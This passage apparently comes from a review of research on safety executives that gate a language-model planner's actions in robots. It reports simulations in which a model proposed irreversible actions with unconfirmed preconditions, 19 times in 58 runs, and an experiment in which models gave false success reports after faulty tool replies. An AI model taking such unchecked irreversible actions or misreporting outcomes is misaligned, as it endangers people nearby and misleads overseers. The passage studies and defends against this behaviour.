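The main theorem states that, if the measurements are correct, no irreversible action runs on a false precondition, whatever the planner proposes. This is a precedence property, like ¬remove W approved, so a planner that never proposes anything satisfies it. A separate completion theorem states that every run ends either with the goal confirmed or in a hold, where the executive has established that a blocked action cannot safely go ahead during the mission. The completion theorem requires a planner that always finds a valid plan if one exists, and nobody can prove that a language model does so.

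*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) guarantees termination without that requirement by limiting retries, so that a question-answering agent always ends with an accepted answer or a refusal. In a robot, however, a planner's refusal to plan does not by itself stop the robot.

Huang and colleagues first tested their executive in simplified simulations, with a search algorithm in place of the language model. They compared it with a rule that runs any action whose preconditions are not known to be false. In the comparison rule's trials without deliberately faulty plans, 1,938 plans included an irreversible action, but only 48 of them placed sensing before it. The algorithm looked for the shortest plan and assumed that unknown facts were favourable, so adding a measurement usually only made the plan longer. The comparison rule led to a hazardous action in about 7% of trials with correct measurements,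 while their executive led to none in 21,000.

The theorem does not apply when sensors give wrong readings, so the evaluation also included 5,000 trials in which between 0.1% and 2% of readings were wrong. None contained a hazardous action. At an error rate of 5%, 2 of 1,000 trials did, and at 10%, 4 of 1,000 did. In the detailed rover simulation, 0.72% of readings were wrong, which is within the range that produced no hazardous actions. But each error rate had only 1,000 trials, and finding no hazardous actions in 1,000 trials is compatible with up to 0.3% of trials containing one. The errors were also independent, so the trials do not cover cases such as a shadow that repeatedly causes wrong readings from the same camera.

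The detailed simulation used a real language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In 58 runs, it proposed an irreversible action with an unconfirmed precondition 19 times, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. The executive withheld all 23. It completed 48 of the runs, and none contained a hazardous action.

The safety theorem does not guarantee that the planner will respond to a hazard. In one mission, after the rover had replaced a failed battery, the unit overheated because a shutter was closed. The language model changed its plan, opened the shutter, waited for the unit to cool and reset it. This worked in all three runs, but the executive only permitted those actions and did not require them. The theorem would still have held if the language model had ignored the temperature.

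The rule would need changes before it could protect people in a hospital corridor. Driving is reversible in that the robot can drive back, so the executive would let it drive without confirmation that the path was clear. The planner is also too slow. Its median call took 16.1 seconds, during which the researchers stopped the mission clock, but the faster delivery robot has half a second before its brakes must act. The executive should therefore send the stop command itself without waiting for a plan, as it should with any slow planner. An engineer can then prove □(s → ◇c) for the executive's code, whatever the language model outputs.

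### Checking the outcome instead of the report

A language model may report that a command succeeded because the tool it called reported success. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) tested whether access to the resulting state corrects such reports. The experiment used three language models and software tools, not robots. Wang made some tools report success when the requested change had not happened, or failure when it had. The experiment included 144 matched pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair had the same task, fault and language model, but only one had access to the resulting state.

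Checking the outcome reduced the rate of incorrect final claims by 28 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 18 to 37.5 points). The size of the reduction depended strongly on the model. Because Wang injected the faults, the result does not measure how often false reports occur in normal use.

When a command times out, the language model cannot determine whether the action happened and the reply was lost, or the action never happened. Better reasoning cannot replace that missing information. The robot can resend a stop command, because stopping twice does no harm. Dispensing a dose of medicine twice could do harm, so the robot has to check the compartment before it resends that command.

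Checking an independent motion sensor after each stop command would correct a false report that the delivery robot had stopped, but would not by itself stop the robot.
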